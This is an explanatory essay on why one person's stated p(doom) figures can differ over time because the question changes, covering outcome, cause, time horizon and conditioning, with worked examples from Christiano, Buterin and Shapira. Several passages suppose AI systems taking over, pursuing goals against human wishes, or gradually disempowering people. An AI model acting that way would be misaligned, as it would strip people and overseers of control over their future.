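# Comparing one person's p(doom) statements over time: changed beliefs and changed definitions

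## What a p(doom) figure says and what it leaves out

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence leads to a catastrophe. Researchers, company heads and commentators state it as a percentage in interviews and on social media, and several websites collect the figures in tables. Many of these people have given more than one figure over the years. A change from 10% in 2023 to 25% in 2025 shows that someone has grown more worried only if both figures answer the same question, though readers tend to take any such change as a change of mind.

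A person's p(doom) figure can change even when their beliefs don't. Suppose a researcher, Anna, pictures a hundred equally likely ways the century could go. In 80 of them, somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. In 10 of those 80 futures, AI kills every human before 2100, and in another 10, people survive but permanently lose control over their future. She thinks AI does neither without AGI. In 2023 an interviewer asks her how likely AI is to wipe out humanity this century, and she answers 10%. In 2025 another interviewer asks how likely it is that "we lose" if AGI arrives. She counts 20 bad futures among the 80 with AGI and answers 25%. A newspaper might report that her p(doom) had more than doubled, but she held the same beliefs both times. Counting loss of control as well as death took her from 10% to 20%,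 and leaving out the futures without AGI took her from 20% to 25%.

The abbreviation probably comes from a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the dangers of AI. For years, few people outside that forum and AI research used it. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the field's best-known scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly of the risks.

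AI extinction risk drew mass attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that his resignation post, which accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. The article also cites older figures, including Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Two others don't specify an event: Elon Musk put "the risk" at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

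### Belief, supposition and revision

All these figures are subjective probabilities. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, define a subjective probability as a person's degree of belief in a proposition, given the information they have at the time. They contrast it with the frequency view, on which a probability is a property of a population of similar events, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. A subjectivist is willing to assign a probability to a one-off event such as the end of humanity, while a frequentist is not.

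Two people can hold different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) illustrates this with an oil field. The company president, going by long experience, gives a 20% chance of recoverable oil. A technical expert who has just studied the seismic data gives 60%, and a worker at the site, where the drill has struck oil, gives 100%. Each figure fits what that person knows, and none is "the" probability of oil. A p(doom) figure is likewise one person's probability at a particular date.

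A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming another happens. It equals the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the thing assumed: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), where the bar means "given". Anna's 25% is 0.20 / 0.80. She could answer without believing that AGI was coming, because the question covers only the futures in which it arrives.

Belief revision uses the same arithmetic, but the person has now learned something. Henrion and colleagues write P(X | s) for the probability of X given a person's background knowledge s, and P(X | E, s) for the revised probability once the person has also learned evidence E. Suppose Anna reads a test result that she thinks is twice as likely in futures heading for extinction as in other futures. Her odds of extinction rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and her probability rises from 10% to about 18%. She has changed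 her answer to the same question, which is what people usually assume has happened when they see a p(doom) rise.

News can also change one of Anna's figures without changing the other. If somebody builds AGI and Anna learns nothing else, the 20 futures without it drop out, and she revises her probability of extinction by 2100 from 10 in 100 to 10 in 80, or 12.5%. Her estimate of extinction given AGI was already 12.5% and doesn't change. Whether Anna "updated" on the arrival of AGI therefore depends on which figure she had been giving.

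### What a complete statement has to specify

Isaac King's LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several meanings of the term. It can mean the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, or within 80 to 200 years. It can also mean the probability that, if AGI arrives, people die shortly afterward, or the same probability for superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. King estimates that there are about ten more meanings. He adds that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills everyone, and that many people also include nuclear war and climate change.

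King was worried about two people talking past each other. The same thing can happen between a person and her own interview of two years before. His examples vary in several respects at once, and it helps to separate them:

| Element | What it settles | Readings in use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What has to happen | Every human dies; most humans die; people survive without control over their future |
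| Cause | What has to bring it about | AI systems pursuing their own goals; people using AI as a weapon; anything, including nuclear war |
| Horizon | By when | Within ten years; by 2100; ever |
| Condition | What the speaker takes as given | Nothing; that AGI exists; that superintelligence exists; that nobody adds new safeguards |
| Standpoint | Whose judgement it is | The speaker's own reading of the arguments; the speaker's belief after giving weight to what others think |

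Standpoint is easy to overlook because it concerns the speaker, not the event. Someone may find the arguments for catastrophe convincing but lower her figure out of respect for the many well-informed people who do not. She might then sincerely hold an independent impression of 40% and an all-things-considered belief of 15%.

A statement that includes all five elements is clumsy: "Going by the arguments alone, and counting the futures in which nobody builds AGI, I give a 10% chance that AI systems acting against human wishes kill every human before 1 January 2100." On podcasts, people use a shorter version, which can be very misleading. A reader of King's post sketched a conversation in which Alice puts her p(doom) at 90% and Bob puts his at 5%. Alice means that humanity loses control over its future. Bob thinks that outcome is 95% likely, but he accepts it as a consequence of progress and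 gives his figure for something worse. Their p(doom) figures are 85 points apart, but their estimates for loss of control differ by only 5. They disagree about whether losing control would be acceptable, which the two p(doom) figures don't show.

### The clarity test

Decision analysis, the discipline that helps organisations choose under uncertainty, uses the clarity test to check for vague questions. Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) says the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about". It involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can look up any fact about the future but has no expertise or analytical ability. An event is clearly defined if he can answer a question about it immediately, without asking for clarification.

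Even a quantity that seems well defined can fail the clairvoyant test. SmartOrg gives the example of a company's production costs in 2010. The clairvoyant would need to know whether to use today's dollars or 2010 dollars, and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs.

Even someone who knew everything that will happen couldn't say whether things with AI "go really badly", because the speaker never said what counts. The phrase might or might not cover fifty million deaths, a worldwide dictatorship that lasts a century and then falls, or a future in which people live in comfort but decide nothing. Two figures for that phrase, given two years apart, can differ because the speaker drew the line in a different place each time, and nobody, perhaps not even the speaker, could tell.

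"No humans alive on 1 January 2100" is much clearer, because the clairvoyant can look at that date and answer yes or no. Someone could still ask whether heavily modified descendants or minds running on computers count as human, but few people's figures would change much as a result. Adding "because of AI" makes the question ambiguous again. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus that kills everyone, the clairvoyant sees the whole sequence but still needs a rule for what counts as the cause. Conditional questions such as "extinction given AGI" have a different problem. If nobody ever builds AGI, the clairvoyant can say so but has no outcome to look up.

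A question can pass the test and still be the wrong one to ask. Many people who worry about AI worry most about a permanent loss of human control, which is hard to put in terms that a clairvoyant could check, and a question about the number of living humans in 2100 does not cover it. The test also does not apply to standpoint, meaning whether a speaker had adjusted her figure for other people's views, because no fact about the future would reveal that.

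### King's case for dropping the term

King wants people who care about these risks to stop using "p(doom)" entirely, partly because the term is ambiguous. Its different meanings also involve different disagreements. One person may doubt that language models can become AGI at all, another that AGI would quickly become superintelligence, and a third that superintelligence would be hard to align with human interests. A percentage alone doesn't show which of these claims is in dispute.

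He also thinks the term persuades nobody. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the claim that AI may kill everyone odd, and combining the two makes it easy to reply that somebody made the number up. He points out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change kept their probability estimates largely to academic settings. Finally, outsiders now use the term to mock "doomers", and some insiders give a high figure to show that they belong.

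King calls the post speculation informed by arguments on Twitter, and his claims about persuasion deserve no more weight than that. The remark about badges matters when comparing a person's figures over time, because someone who gives a figure partly to fit in may change it when they are among different people.

He recommends describing the exact class of events to people who understand probability, and using ordinary words such as "it's risky" with everyone else. But ordinary words are ambiguous too. In seminars with executives of large companies, SmartOrg asked participants to put ranges on everyday terms, and people in the same room regularly gave ranges that did not overlap. One might take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 30%, and another under 5%. The exercise was informal, by the book's own account, but it is enough to show that dropping the number does not make the message clear.

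In a reply to King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter defends using a number. Many people had dismissed earlier arguments about existential risk as a kind of mathematical blackmail, in which a minuscule probability justified unlimited spending. The commenter thinks the arguments are now better received because of the message that the probability is not minuscule, and conveying that requires a rough figure. Another commenter suggests that the term's ambiguity used to matter less because one scenario dominated discussion, in which AGI rapidly gains a decisive advantage over everybody. In that scenario, doom within a few years of AGI and doom in general have nearly the same probability. People now fear a much wider range of scenarios, some of them slow, so distinctions that people could once ignore now change the answer. King's argument about ambiguity has therefore become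 stronger, and it is a reason to state estimates more fully whether or not people keep using the term.

### Unlike figures in one column

Loose p(doom) figures end up in work that needs exact ones. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner should accept in exchange for the faster growth that transformative AI might bring. They define transformative AI as AI that outperforms humans at every economically valuable task. In one table, they present nine estimates as values of a single quantity. The estimates come from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI and range from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to over 95% for the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

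Even within the paper, p(doom) has more than one definition. According to a footnote, it typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century, but the paper's formula also covers permanent disempowerment. The economists note that anyone filling in the formula must also choose a time horizon, but the table has no column for one. Amodei appears at 10–25%, and the upper figure matches his answer about things going "really, really badly". Hinton appears at 50%, while Axios reports 10–20%; he has given both figures, on different bases. The text also puts Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, at about 50%, although his 2023 figures ranged from roughly 20% to 50% depending on the outcome. The formula also leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, which Axios includes under "doom".

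The formula itself shows how much a shared column can hide. It has four parts: p₁, the probability that transformative AI arrives; p₂, that it then takes over the key decisions; p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing; and p₄, that an AI with good goals at the outset cannot correct them when circumstances change. Doom comes by either of two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The paper pairs Bengio's 20% with a scenario in which all four inputs are one half, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. It pairs Amodei's range with a scenario in which transformative AI is certain to arrive and the probabilities of takeover, misalignment and failure to correct are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5. That gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. These totals are close, but dividing each by p₁ gives the probability of doom if transformative AI arrives, which is 37.5% in the first scenario and 19.5% in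 the second. Growiec and Prettner stress that the four inputs are their own illustrations and that nobody should attribute them to the people named. The illustration is useful because it shows that two people can agree on one version of the question and differ by a factor of almost two on another.

None of this overturns the paper's main result, that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies heavy spending on safety, because that result does not rest on any one person's estimate. But comparing the level of risk the planner would tolerate with what experts say they expect can mislead. The planner's calculation sets the value of the future to zero when people die, whereas a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" covers a wider and vaguer range of outcomes. The comparison would therefore overstate the danger of extinction by an unknown amount. The paper makes a similar mistake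 when it reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. Ord gave that figure for existential catastrophe, which the paper's own footnote defines to include futures in which humans survive in a drastically and irreversibly worse state.

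## Which outcome counts as doom

Toby Ord's one in six is his estimate for "existential catastrophe", a term philosophers designed to cover more than extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced the idea of existential risk, and his definition covers outcomes that either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically" curtail its potential. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) divides existential catastrophes into three kinds: human extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and a civilisation that survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. Ord speaks of "humanity", but he does not mean to leave out animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*, as he explains in a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*

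Speakers who give a p(doom) may have this broad idea in mind, or only extinction, or something in between.

### How the outcomes fit together

Extinction is the narrowest of the usual outcomes. An event that kills everyone also kills most people, so "most humans die" must be at least as likely as "AI kills everyone" over the same period. How much more likely depends on how many people the speaker thinks would survive a disaster. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found death tolls from an AI takeover below 5% and above 95% both more plausible than one near 35%. Someone with that view will give similar figures for most people dying and for nearly everyone dying. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people and still thinks literal extinction unlikely, so his figure for most people dying would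 be far above his figure for extinction.

An AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human values come to govern the world, would not necessarily involve mass death, because those systems might let people live. A war with AI-designed weapons could also kill most of humanity without putting any AI in charge.

Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but lose control over their future for good, for example through a takeover. It can't happen together with extinction, so a speaker who starts counting both as doom adds the two probabilities in full, as Anna did.

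Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows that not every extinction is an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, and an extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to decisions. Extinction also might not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient AI replaced people. Greaves adds that even a takeover by AI without feelings might not qualify if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Some existential catastrophes would leave people alive, such as a nuclear war that reduced humanity to subsistence level forever, or a worldwide dictatorship that never fell. She suggests counting any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

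On that definition, whether an outcome counts depends partly on the speaker's values. One LessWrong commenter thinks AI systems would probably look after the universe better than people would, and so worries about doom but not about existential risk. The word "permanent" also makes the definition hard to apply. Greaves points out that someone living just after a totalitarian takeover couldn't be certain that it would last, and so couldn't be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened.

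"Catastrophe" by itself can mean something much less severe than existential catastrophe. Some people use "global catastrophe" for the loss of a tenth of the world's population, which humanity could recover from. A speaker who uses the word this way may well give a higher probability for catastrophe than for existential catastrophe.

A person's p(doom) can be much higher under a wide definition of doom than under a narrow one. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used sets of comparable past events to estimate how an encounter with superhuman AI might go. His estimate of how much control AI would gain over the world was far higher than his estimate of the chance of human extinction. His estimate of existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, fell between the two. He calls the exercise rough and non-academic, so the ordering is more useful than the exact values.

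### Christiano's answers on a single day

In April 2023 Paul Christiano posted his answers to several versions of the p(doom) question at once. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces them in full.

He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for humans building systems that take over and 7% for a later takeover by smarter AI that the first systems build. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 11 of those points, and other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism, for 9. His largest figure was 46%, for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. It combined the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other failures, such as people driving themselves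 crazy, making unwise commitments or creating a permanent dystopia.

The parts fit into a grid:

| | Most humans die within ten years | Most humans survive those ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% |
| AI does not take over, but the future is irreversibly worse | 9% | 15% |

The top row of the grid is takeover, and the left-hand column is mass death. Their totals are similar, 22% and 20%, but only about half of each is in the cell they share. The whole grid adds up to 46%, and the remaining 54% is the probability that none of these outcomes happens.

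All these figures come from one post, so a change of mind can't explain the differences between them. If Christiano had instead given 11%, 22% and 46% to three interviewers, a year apart, he would have seemed to be growing steadily more pessimistic.

Half of Christiano's takeover probability is in futures where most people survive the ten years. In the comments he explained that people might survive mainly because AI systems cared about them a little. Someone who thought AI would not care at all could give the same probability of takeover but a far higher probability of mass death.

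Even this unusually careful list leaves some definitions unclear. Christiano says he meant more than half of humanity by "most", but he labelled the 9% "extinction" when he added it to the total. He later called that label imprecise, explaining that he had assumed extinction was about as likely as the death of most humans when the cause was not a takeover. He gave no separate figure for extinction. A reader also asked whether "some day further down the line" meant within the ten years. He replied that nearly all his takeover probability fell inside that period, but that his views weren't precise enough to distinguish the two readings.

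Another reader gave 80–90% to the event Christiano put at 46%, and was surprised that the two estimates were so close, having thought Christiano's number was nearer 20% than 50%. The reader had apparently been comparing their own estimate for a ruined future with Christiano's estimate for something much narrower.

Extinction figures can't be converted into doom figures at a standard rate, because extinction makes up a different share of doom for different people. A later commenter on the post criticised Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who had given about 12% for doom and at least 9% for extinction by 2050. Extinction makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's doom figure, but at most 20 of Christiano's 46 points, or 43%. The commenter's own figures were 10% for extinction by 2050 and 60% for doom, a share of only 17%. Changing the question from extinction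 to doom would raise Buterin's answer by a third at most, more than double Christiano's, and multiply the commenter's by six. Their time limits differ somewhat, since Christiano counts ten years from powerful AI and the others count to 2050, but that can't account for a gap of this size.

### Two headlines from one interview

Christiano also gave an interview that spring to the podcast Bankless. According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023), the hosts asked him how likely a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario" was, and he gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He said he expected about a year of accelerating change, in which many problems would feel like AI problems simply because they came so soon after AI. Counting everything, he said the chance of doom shortly after human-level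 AI might be "more up to" 50/50.

The lower answer corresponds roughly to the top left cell of his grid, and the higher one to the whole grid. His post breaking down the figures was already online when the story reached the press on 3 May, but outlets chose different numbers. Fortune used the lower range in its headline, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023), and quoted both answers in the article. Business Insider used 50% in the headline and opened the article with 10–20%. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (Cuthbertson, 2023) left out the lower range. It opens with Christiano's fear that AI would destroy humanity, so a reader would naturally take 50% as the chance of that, but Christiano's figure for most humans dying was 20%.

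Other outlets varied the event as well as the number. Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the lower range. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave 50%, but noted that Christiano thought mass death much less likely. The podcast's own earlier newsletter was vaguer than any of them. Hoffman's *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano* gave a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI leads to a "catastrophic outcome", without mentioning takeover or deaths.

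Christiano repeated his earlier estimate of 10–20% in the same interview that produced the 50% figure the Independent reported in May 2023. Someone compiling his views from secondary sources could easily miss this and conclude that his p(doom) had at least doubled in seven weeks, because Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 10–20% in March. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 the day after that list appeared would be a plausible reason for such a change.

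### Alive but powerless

People disagree most about whether to call a future "doom" when some humans survive in it. A LessWrong contributor gives the example of AI systems that take almost all of the roughly four billion galaxies within reach of Earth and leave people the solar system. The contributor argues that this is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, because humanity has permanently lost nearly everything it might have had. A commenter in a related discussion thought it sounded like a good outcome.

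A p(doom) of 20% is therefore compatible with a 90–98% chance of existential catastrophe. In a hundred futures, 20 might end in something the speaker calls doom, and another 70 to 78 might leave people alive with a small fraction of what they could have had. The contributor uses the 90–98% range to illustrate how large a gap the definitions allow, and does not derive it from evidence. The actual gap for any speaker depends on how likely they think it is that people survive but lose most of their potential.

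The contributor suspects that some people benefit from the confusion. An optimist can defend a low p(doom) by counting only extinction and let the audience assume that humanity will probably keep control of its future, while a pessimist who puts extinction at only 50% can claim a very high p(doom) by also counting disempowerment. The same post cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who gave his "x-risk" probability as 0–10%. The contributor finds that estimate unusual if Mann was using Bostrom's definition, but Mann may have meant extinction.

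Several readers thought this stretched the words too far. One argued that people judge the future against what they have now, so it is absurd to put the loss of galaxies nobody owns in the same category as everyone's violent death. When people call a war "existential" for a country, they mean that it could destroy the country rather than limit its growth. Greaves has some sympathy with this complaint about the word but thinks it shows only that the wider idea needs a better name. Another reader questioned whether the example meets Bostrom's definition, which refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" and so includes AI that people created. If the AI systems did something worthwhile with the other galaxies, their takeover would not have destroyed that life's potential. And an AI that chose to spare the solar system presumably has values that are not wholly alien.

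People also disagree about how much of its potential humanity must lose for an outcome to count as doom. One commenter who generally follows Bostrom counts only losses of more than about 99.999%, because otherwise a future that achieved 1% of what was possible, and was wonderful for everyone in it, would count as a catastrophe.

Some readers see little point in settling which outcome counts as doom, because they doubt that an AI would seize most of the universe and still leave humans alone. They therefore give doom, extinction and existential catastrophe nearly the same probability. The contributor replied that a word's meaning shouldn't depend on the speaker's forecast, since people with different forecasts would then misunderstand each other.

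That reply matters even more for one person's record, because forecasts change. Suppose someone puts AI takeover at 60% and believes that any takeover would kill everyone. Her p(doom) is 60% whether or not "doom" includes outcomes with survivors, so she doesn't need to decide. Two years later she still puts takeover at 60%, but now thinks half of takeovers would leave people alive. If she counts disempowerment as doom, her figure stays at 60%, and if she counts only extinction, it falls to 30%. Her forecast has changed in the same way in both cases, but the number she publishes now depends on which definition she chooses.

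In a small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, 21 respondents were given a list of possible futures, ordered from worst to mildest, and asked to pick the mildest they would still call doom. The list began with mass suffering and extinction, then moved through a thousand people living forever on a space station to an AI that takes control after a tenth of humanity has died. Later entries included bloodless takeovers in which human welfare rises rapidly but AI stops people from settling space. About 80% of respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

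The answers of 21 volunteers from one forum can't establish what the public, or even AI researchers, mean by "doom". The result is still striking because, as the organiser noted, many people concerned with the long-term future regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare rises. One critic objected to the list of scenarios, arguing that several of the middle ones are unstable and that people who are powerless and in the way end up dead.

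Assuming AGI arrives, the organiser gave 15% to a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 60% to disempowerment without one. The two can't both happen, so the organiser's p(doom) is 15% if only the catastrophe counts as doom and 75% if disempowerment counts too. The organiser counted even a gentle takeover as doom because the long-term future would lose so much of its value, but most respondents wouldn't have counted it.

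### What has to cause it

Even when the outcome is fixed, a p(doom) figure depends on which causes the speaker counts. The broadest definition includes disasters caused by AI systems with their own goals, disasters caused by people using AI as a weapon, and disasters in which AI only plays a part, such as a nuclear war between two countries racing to build AI.

Christiano's 46% includes outcomes that AI may not have caused. Takeover accounts for 22 points, and people acting badly or foolishly could account for much of the other 24. His 9% for mass death without takeover covers both deaths that follow directly from building AI and deaths "during a period of rapid change shortly thereafter". A war in that period would count even if nobody could trace it to AI. The reader who had given 80–90% asked what to call such an estimate, since most of it did not seem to be risk "from AI".

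The effect of counting more causes varies as much as the effect of counting more outcomes. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% chance of existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100, according to the newsletter Future Matters. Takeover made up about four fifths of their total AI risk, so including every AI-related cause would raise their figure to about 31%. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum defines p(doom) as misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and puts it at 2.6%, but gives perhaps 8% to people using AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two risks don't overlap, counting both would roughly quadruple the writer's figure.

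Matthew Barnett considered two definitions of doom in a June 2023 reply to *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low, what scenarios make up the bulk of your expectations for an OK outcome?* If doom meant AI suddenly taking over the world and quickly killing everyone, his probability was in the single digits. If it meant human extinction or disempowerment from any cause, his probability was higher, especially over very long periods. The definitions differ in outcome, cause and speed, so the reply doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the higher probability. Because he gave both answers, readers can avoid mistaking a later, higher estimate under the second definition for a rise in his estimate under the first.

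Disempowerment may also happen without anyone intending it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this need weakens as AI replaces people in more roles. Humanity could permanently lose its influence through a series of ordinary decisions, without an AI rebellion or a terrorist attack.

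The paper gave this possibility a name that people now use, but some p(doom) estimates already included it. Nearly two years earlier, Christiano had assigned 15% to the future being ruined without a takeover or mass death, and Barnett had already separated sudden takeover from disempowerment in general. The organiser of the forum poll gives some weight to gradual disempowerment, and told respondents to count it as extinction if it ended in extinction, but does not credit the paper with changing the definition. If someone's p(doom) rose after January 2025, the paper may have persuaded them that a gradual loss of control was more likely, or that it should count as doom. Only the first would be a change in what they expect to happen, and we would need a statement from the speaker to tell which it was.

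## By what date

A gradual loss of control could take decades, so whether a p(doom) figure includes it depends partly on how far ahead the speaker looks. The campaign group PauseAI warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people often leave out the time horizon, which makes their figures hard to compare.

People who do set a time limit do so in one of three ways. Some name a fixed date, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did when he estimated the risk by 2070. Some use a rolling window such as "the next 30 years", whose end moves a year later every year. Others count from an event, as Christiano did when he estimated the risk in the ten years after powerful AI is built. An estimate with no limit covers the whole future.

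### The risk in a single year

To compare figures for different periods, it helps to work out the hazard rate behind each one. This is the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year, assuming that it hasn't happened already. If the hazard rate h is the same every year, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through n years in a row with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. The probability of a catastrophe within n years is therefore:

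P(n) = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose somebody gives 10% for the next 30 years. Then (1 − h)³⁰ is 0.9, and h is about 0.35% a year. That yearly risk adds up to about 3.5% over ten years and about 30% over a hundred. The same calculation for a 10% estimate with other horizons gives very different results:

| Statement | Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10% in the next 100 years" | 0.11% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
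| "10% in the next 30 years" | 0.35% | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| "10% in the next 10 years" | 1.05% | 10% | 27% | 65% |

Someone who says "10% in 30 years" in one interview and "10% in the next decade" in a later one has roughly tripled their estimate of the yearly risk. A list of p(doom) values with no column for the time horizon would show 10% both times.

With a fixed end date, the figure should fall as safe years pass, because fewer years of risk remain. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives 10% for the 30 years to 2056. If nothing happens by 2036 and she thinks each year is as dangerous as before, her figure for the remaining 20 years should be about 6.8%. If she still says "10% by 2056" in 2036, her estimate of the yearly risk has gone up by half. If she instead says "10% in the next 30 years" in both 2026 and 2036, her estimate of the yearly risk hasn't changed.

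Most people's p(doom) statements are only two or three years apart, so this effect is usually small. Two safe years would reduce a 10% chance of doom by 2056 to about 9.4%, and few people state their estimates that precisely. The effect matters more for short horizons. Two safe years would reduce a 10% chance over a fixed ten-year period to about 8%.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe stays constant, however small it is, the total probability approaches 100% as the horizon lengthens. At 0.35% a year, catastrophe becomes more likely than not after about 200 years. Anyone who gives an open-ended p(doom) of 10% or 20% must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall to almost nothing eventually.

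### When the danger comes with AGI

A constant yearly risk is a reasonable model for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one year as in another. It is a poor model for AI if most of the danger comes around the arrival of AGI. The risk would then be low while AI remains too weak to threaten everyone, high for a few years, and low again if people survive those years.

Suppose another forecaster, Ben, also gives 10% for extinction in the next 30 years, but thinks it can happen only soon after AGI arrives. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, he expects 8 in which AGI arrives in the first decade, 40 in which it arrives in the second, 32 in which it arrives in the third, and 20 in which it arrives later or never. He thinks one in eight arrivals leads to extinction, so he counts one extinction in the first decade, five in the second and four in the third.

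| Period | Constant yearly risk | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Next 10 years | 3.5% | 1% |
| Next 30 years | 10% | 10% |
| Next 100 years | 30% | At most 12.5% |
| The last 20 of the 30 years, if AGI hasn't arrived by then | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| The last 10 of the 30 years, if AGI hasn't arrived by then | 3.5% | 7.7% |

After ten years without AGI, Ben's figure for the original end date has barely moved. He can rule out the 8 futures in which AGI came early, but 9 of the remaining 92 still end in extinction. He treats safe years before AGI as weak evidence of safety because he never expected them to be dangerous. If AGI arrives and people survive the period that worries him, his figure drops at once to almost nothing.

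Lengthening Ben's horizon also makes less difference. Even if AGI arrived within the century in all 20 remaining futures, that would add only 2.5 percentage points to his 10%.

The rule that moving from "10% in 30 years" to "10% in the next decade" triples the risk doesn't hold for Ben either. His figure for the next decade was 1%, so saying 10% would be a tenfold increase. Another forecaster might have expected AGI in the first decade in 64 of the hundred futures, with the same one-in-eight chance of extinction. Her ten-year figure would already have been 8%, so 10% would be a small change. A dated figure can also rise merely because the speaker expects AGI sooner. We need to know when someone thinks the danger will come to work out how much a change of horizon should move their figure.

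### Shapira's 50%

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, has repeatedly given a p(doom) of about 50%, but with different dates. In July 2024, after a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Shapira put it "on the order of 50%" and named no date. Shapira gave a 50% chance that civilisation ends by 2040 on a later episode with the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, and said about 50% by 2050 in 2026.

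If doom means the same thing each time, its probability by 2050 must be at least as high as by 2040, and its probability with no time limit at least as high as either. Shapira could therefore have given all three answers without changing his beliefs only if he thinks that doom, if it comes at all, will almost certainly come by 2040. That view is coherent for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it would settle humanity's fate quickly. If he instead thought the yearly risk was constant, 50% by 2040 would imply about 70% by 2050, and his more recent answer would mean that his estimate of the risk had fallen a lot.

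The numbers are probably too rough for us to choose between these explanations. "On the order of 50%" could easily mean 40% or 60%, and the end of civilisation may not be exactly what he means by doom.

### Buterin with and without a date

Vitalik Buterin's stated p(doom) went from about 10% in 2023 to 8–9% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The question also changed over that period, so the small dip and later rise may not reflect a change in his beliefs.

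Buterin's 2023 estimate of 10% has been described in two ways, neither with an end date. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2024 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said it was for "a terrible outcome from AI, like extinction". PauseAI lists it as a figure for AI takeover. When Wiblin asked whether 10% was still about right, Buterin said he had moved down slightly, to "maybe 9%, maybe 8%".

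Buterin lowered his figure partly because of timing. He thought AI had improved less between March 2023 and March 2024 than in the year before, so scenarios in which everything goes wrong within five years seemed less likely. With a near end date, that would lower his figure directly, because some of the catastrophes he feared would now come too late to count. With no end date, a delay lowers the figure only if it also makes a catastrophe less likely. He saw some grounds for thinking so, since companies seemed somewhat more willing to go slowly and concern about AI risk had spread well beyond a small group of enthusiasts. He didn't say how much of the fall came from the delay itself.

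As a guest on *Doom Debates* in August 2025, he gave a 12% chance of doom with no date and at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050. The 2024 exchange doesn't make clear whether he meant extinction by mid-century or doom at any time. His estimate had hardly changed if he meant the first, and had risen by between a third and a half if he meant the second.

The two 2025 figures leave at most 3 percentage points for every other kind of doom, including extinction after 2050 and any future in which people survive without control. In the 2024 interview, Buterin said he took seriously the fear that AI would create a totalitarian world government, and described a "Big Brother from which there is no escape". If he counts that as doom, 3 points is a narrow margin for both that and extinction after 2050.

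The two figures are consistent, but together they imply that he expects most of the danger before 2050. At a constant yearly risk, 9% by 2050 would grow to about 31% by 2125, far above his 12% for all time. Someone who expects AGI well before 2050, and thinks the worst danger will pass soon afterward, could hold both estimates. He may also have given the two figures without checking what they implied together, as people often do in conversation.

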